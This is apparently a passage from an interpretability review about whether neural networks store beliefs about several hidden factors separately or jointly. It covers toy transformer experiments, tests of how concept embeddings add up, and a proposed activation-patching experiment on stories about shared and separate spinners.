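Ana and Ben illustrate the difference. If the belief starts out unlinked and a report favors a move by 4 to 1 for Ana and by 3 to 2 for Ben, the probabilities of the four cases become 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. Each is a product of Ana's and Ben's separate probabilities, so two numbers, 0.8 and 0.6, still describe the belief completely. If the report instead says that Ana and Ben made the same decision, it rules out the two mixed cases and produces the linked belief, which two numbers can't describe.

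### When separate records cost accuracy

Shai and colleagues returned to five independent factors and replaced some of the tokens at random to make the factors dependent in a way that the tokens don't resolve. The replacement links the factors because the observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine.

Suppose a token indicates that both Ana and Ben have moved, but half of all such tokens are chosen at random from the four cases. Starting from the unlinked belief, the probability that both moved becomes 0.625 and each other case gets 0.125, so each person has moved with probability 0.75. If Ana turns out not to have moved, the token must have been random, and Ben's probability falls to 0.5. If she has moved, his rises to 0.83. A record that contains only 0.75 for each person can't produce either update.

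The researchers added noise by replacing 0.1 to 50 percent of tokens. At every noise level, the model's activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though a model that keeps only separate records predicts less accurately. The noisier models later added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. With up to 5 percent noise, the final dimensions differed little from those without noise. Even at 50 percent, the spread of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

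Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias toward factoring, meaning that the network and its training tend to favor factored solutions even when the data favor another. Early in training, the model does find a factored solution before a joint one. But gradient descent often learns whatever reduces the error most before it learns finer corrections, and here the separate beliefs probably account for most of the possible accuracy, so the same order could occur without such a bias. Training a model on a process in which the separate probabilities are always one half and only the correlations help prediction would show whether it still factors first.

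The 95 percent threshold could also miss the correlations if a model stores them in directions that contribute less than 5 percent of the variance. Such a count also depends on the choice of coordinates, which is Yao and colleagues' general concern.

Factoring isn't specific to transformers. A simple recurrent network with 32 numbers in its state also needed 10 components. One with 64 numbers needed about 16, more than the factored prediction but far fewer than the joint one.

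### Changing one belief and not the other

The five-factor study measured activations but didn't change them. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) added interventions in a setting where two simulated agents each take the other's output as input. A transformer learns to predict the resulting sequence.

Any process that produces two streams of symbols can provably be described as two agents in feedback, so being able to divide a process in two is no evidence that the division is useful. The division helps only if the parts are simpler than the whole. For example, if two agents have three hidden states each and one agent also has three possible actions, a joint belief needs up to 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 3 + 9 − 2 = 10.

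After training, linear regression recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief in one agent's subspace with the belief about that agent from a different sequence. This closed about 98 percent of the gap between the model's original prediction and the one an ideal observer with the new belief would make. Inserting a mixture of the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the model had learned how beliefs relate to tokens instead of memorizing cases. Such edits did not work well for some other processes.

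Separate beliefs may not be enough if the tokens become less specific, which Ehrlich and colleagues call coarse-graining. Suppose one token means "only Ana moved" and another means "only Ben moved", and we replace both with "one of them moved". Given the new token, each case has a probability of 0.5. Separate records for Ana and Ben would again contain (0.5, 0.5) and would lose the fact that exactly one person moved. In the experiments, coarse-graining disrupted the factored representation and could force the model to use more dimensions.

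The main reason for caution about applying the toy results to language models is that ordinary language is often vague, while the tokens in the five-factor study revealed every symbol unless noise had replaced them. The toy models also had only a few factors, with known rules that never changed, and researchers knew in advance which beliefs to look for. A language model has to track people and events that appear in one text and not in the next. Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under even more pressure to factor, because joint representations grow so quickly, but they leave open how to find the factors in a model whose data have no known generator.

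*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tested a case between toy sequences and real text. It generated text by steering along directions from a sparse autoencoder, with a hidden variable that moved among eight states arranged in a ring. A model trained on this text represented the belief about the current state linearly, though less precisely than an ideal observer would. A control model could also estimate a state that had been active for many tokens, so recognizing the current state is weaker evidence than tracking the belief as it changes. Because there was only one hidden variable, the experiment couldn't test whether a model separates several.

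### What each view predicts

The table gives the predictions for five parts with three possible values each.

| View | Dimensions | Does changing one part add the same vector whatever the others are? | Does the order of layers or steps matter? | Smallest change that should work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per part | 5 | Yes | No | One number |
| One subspace per part | 10 | Yes | No | The two numbers in that part's subspace |
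| Joint representation | Up to 242 | No | No | The numbers for every affected combination |
| Path | Depends on what each step stores | No general prediction | Yes | An early step, after which later steps change to match |

Views that give each part a direction and views that give it a subspace make the same prediction about how parts combine, so testing whether parts add can't tell them apart. They differ on how many dimensions a single part can have. Suppose a model places tea, coffee and juice at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A belief split evenly between tea and juice averages to 1, the same point as certainty about coffee. In a plane, the two beliefs can be at different points. An experiment needs parts with at least three possible values to detect this difference, because a single number is enough to represent the probability that a yes-or-no fact is true.

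Someone who prefers the directions view could give tea, coffee and juice a direction each. Beliefs about the drink would then vary in two dimensions, as in the subspace view. The tests for irreducible features address the remaining question of whether that plane works as a unit.

Separate and joint records are similarly hard to tell apart with only two facts, because "Ana and Ben made the same decision" could be one more concept with its own direction, which would supply the third number for the linked belief. With more facts, the number of dimensions can distinguish the two accounts. Ten yes-or-no facts have 45 pairs, so a model that stored the ten separate probabilities and every pairwise correlation would need 55 numbers, while a full joint record would need 1,023. A count between 10 and 55 would suggest that the model keeps a few useful correlations and drops the rest.

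Zhang and McCoy's number sequences already provide good evidence of additivity. But they chose the items randomly and independently, so the networks had no correlations to store.

The order column concerns results that later steps need, as in the two-hop experiments, where swapping the bridge entity changed the answer only if the swap came early enough. Evidence for a path would not decide between the other views, because a joint representation can hold any correlation without a path, and a path can run through separate subspaces.

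### Statistical tests of linearity

A few studies have tested linearity with formal statistics. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove that an image classifier that minimizes its training error recovers the hidden properties behind the images up to a linear map. The proof assumes that each class has a center on a sphere and that its examples scatter around that center in a particular way.

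They also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to Lee and colleagues, linear decoders could predict properties such as an object's size or position from the second-to-last layer significantly better than chance. But as the sky sphere showed, a linear readout doesn't rule out a curved representation.

Comparing linear probes with nonlinear ones tests more directly whether a property is encoded linearly. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) compared the two on 17 such properties in 43,603 images and found that MLP probes improved on linear ones by only 0.01 to 0.03. According to the paper, mistakes in the human labels limit how well any probe can do, which could make the gap look smaller than it is.

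In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether parts add up in unseen combinations. One dataset had 2,458 sentences, each labeled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure movie at a theater in Newark involves a genre, a theater name and a location.

They averaged the embeddings of sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gave one vector for each of 90 combinations. They left out one combination, used the others to estimate a vector for each concept, and added the vectors for the concepts in the left-out combination to predict its vector. As a control, they repeated the test 100 times with the concept labels shuffled among the embeddings. The table shows the average cosine between the predicted and real vectors, and how often the real vector was among the five nearest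 to the prediction.

| Embeddings | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Among nearest five | Among nearest five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

All the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). They are good evidence against a purely joint representation in which every combination has its own orthogonal direction. In such a representation, the missing vector would be orthogonal to all the others, so no sum built from them could point toward it. But the real vector was not among the nearest five in 41 to 48 percent of cases, so the representation may contain interactions between concepts as well as a sum. Incomplete labels could also cause some of these failures, since a theater's name can reveal its location.

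The cosines have to be compared with the shuffled results. An untrained BERT model had a cosine of 0.988, higher than any in the table, but shuffling the labels gave the same value. The control also changes one of the study's conclusions. Guo and colleagues report that additivity in SBERT drops at the last layer, because the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled cosine falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage over chance grows.

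Lee and colleagues object that rejecting one alternative, such as random pairings, doesn't establish that representations are linear, and that this kind of test relies on assumptions about how the data arise. The second objection applies strongly to Reizinger and colleagues' proof. It seems weaker for Guo and colleagues, since shuffling labels requires few assumptions about the shape of the embeddings. A more useful statistical test would compare how well two models of the activations predict unseen combinations, one that only adds up the parts and one that also includes interactions.

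### A proposed experiment on a language model

The following proposed design applies methods from the studies above to matched stories about independent and dependent facts. None of those studies ran this comparison in a pretrained language model.

Each story has two people and two spinners, one silver and one gold, that land on tea, coffee or juice. The text gives the odds for each spinner and which spinner decides each person's drink. If Ana uses the silver spinner and Ben the gold one, their drinks are independent. If both drinks depend on a single spin of the silver spinner, Ana and Ben always get the same drink. Swapping the colors in half of the stories makes "silver" and "gold" equally common in both kinds of story. A repeated color could still reveal whether the drinks are independent, so a third kind of story gives each person a separate silver spinner.

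The researcher first has to check that the model's predictions fit the stories. After "Ana gets tea", the model should predict tea for Ben if they share a spin; otherwise its predictions should match his spinner's odds. If the model fails this check, its activations can't show how it represents dependence.

The independent stories can show how many dimensions the model uses. As the odds vary, beliefs about two drinks should take up two dimensions if each drink has one direction, four if each has a plane, and eight in a joint representation. The test for additivity uses four stories that combine two settings of Ana's odds with two of Ben's, which gives activations h₁₁, h₁₂, h₂₁ and h₂₂. If changing Ana's odds always adds the same vector, then

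h₁₁ − h₁₂ − h₂₁ + h₂₂ = 0

apart from noise. Some pairs of settings, such as mostly tea for Ana and mostly juice for Ben, would be absent when the researcher estimates the subspaces. As in Zhang and McCoy's tests with missing pairs, separate subspaces should predict the activations for these combinations.

The intervention that best separates the views uses two stories with the same odds for each person, one with a shared spin and one without. Separate records of each person's odds would be identical in the two stories, so swapping them should change nothing. A joint representation has four additional dimensions for the relation between the drinks. Swapping only those four should not change the initial prediction for either person, but it should change the prediction for Ben once the model learns that Ana has tea. Swapping random four-dimensional subspaces should not have this effect. Patching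 the whole activation would show how large an effect to expect. The stories with two silver spinners would show whether the swap transfers dependence or only the repeated color.

To test for a path, the researcher could change Ana's drink from tea to coffee in the activations just after the model reads it. If the model updates its belief about Ben in a separate step, that belief should change at a later layer or token, and blocking this later change should restore the original answer. The researcher could also state Ana's drink before the sentence about the spinners in half of the stories. If the final activations and answers are the same in either order, the final belief can be described without the path.

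A transformer might also pass the behavioral check without storing the dependence in any single activation. The sentence about the spinners stays in the text, so the model can attend to it again when it processes the question about Ben. The researcher should therefore repeat the test while blocking attention from the question to that sentence. If the model still predicts each drink correctly but no longer links them, it was relying on the text to keep track of the dependence.
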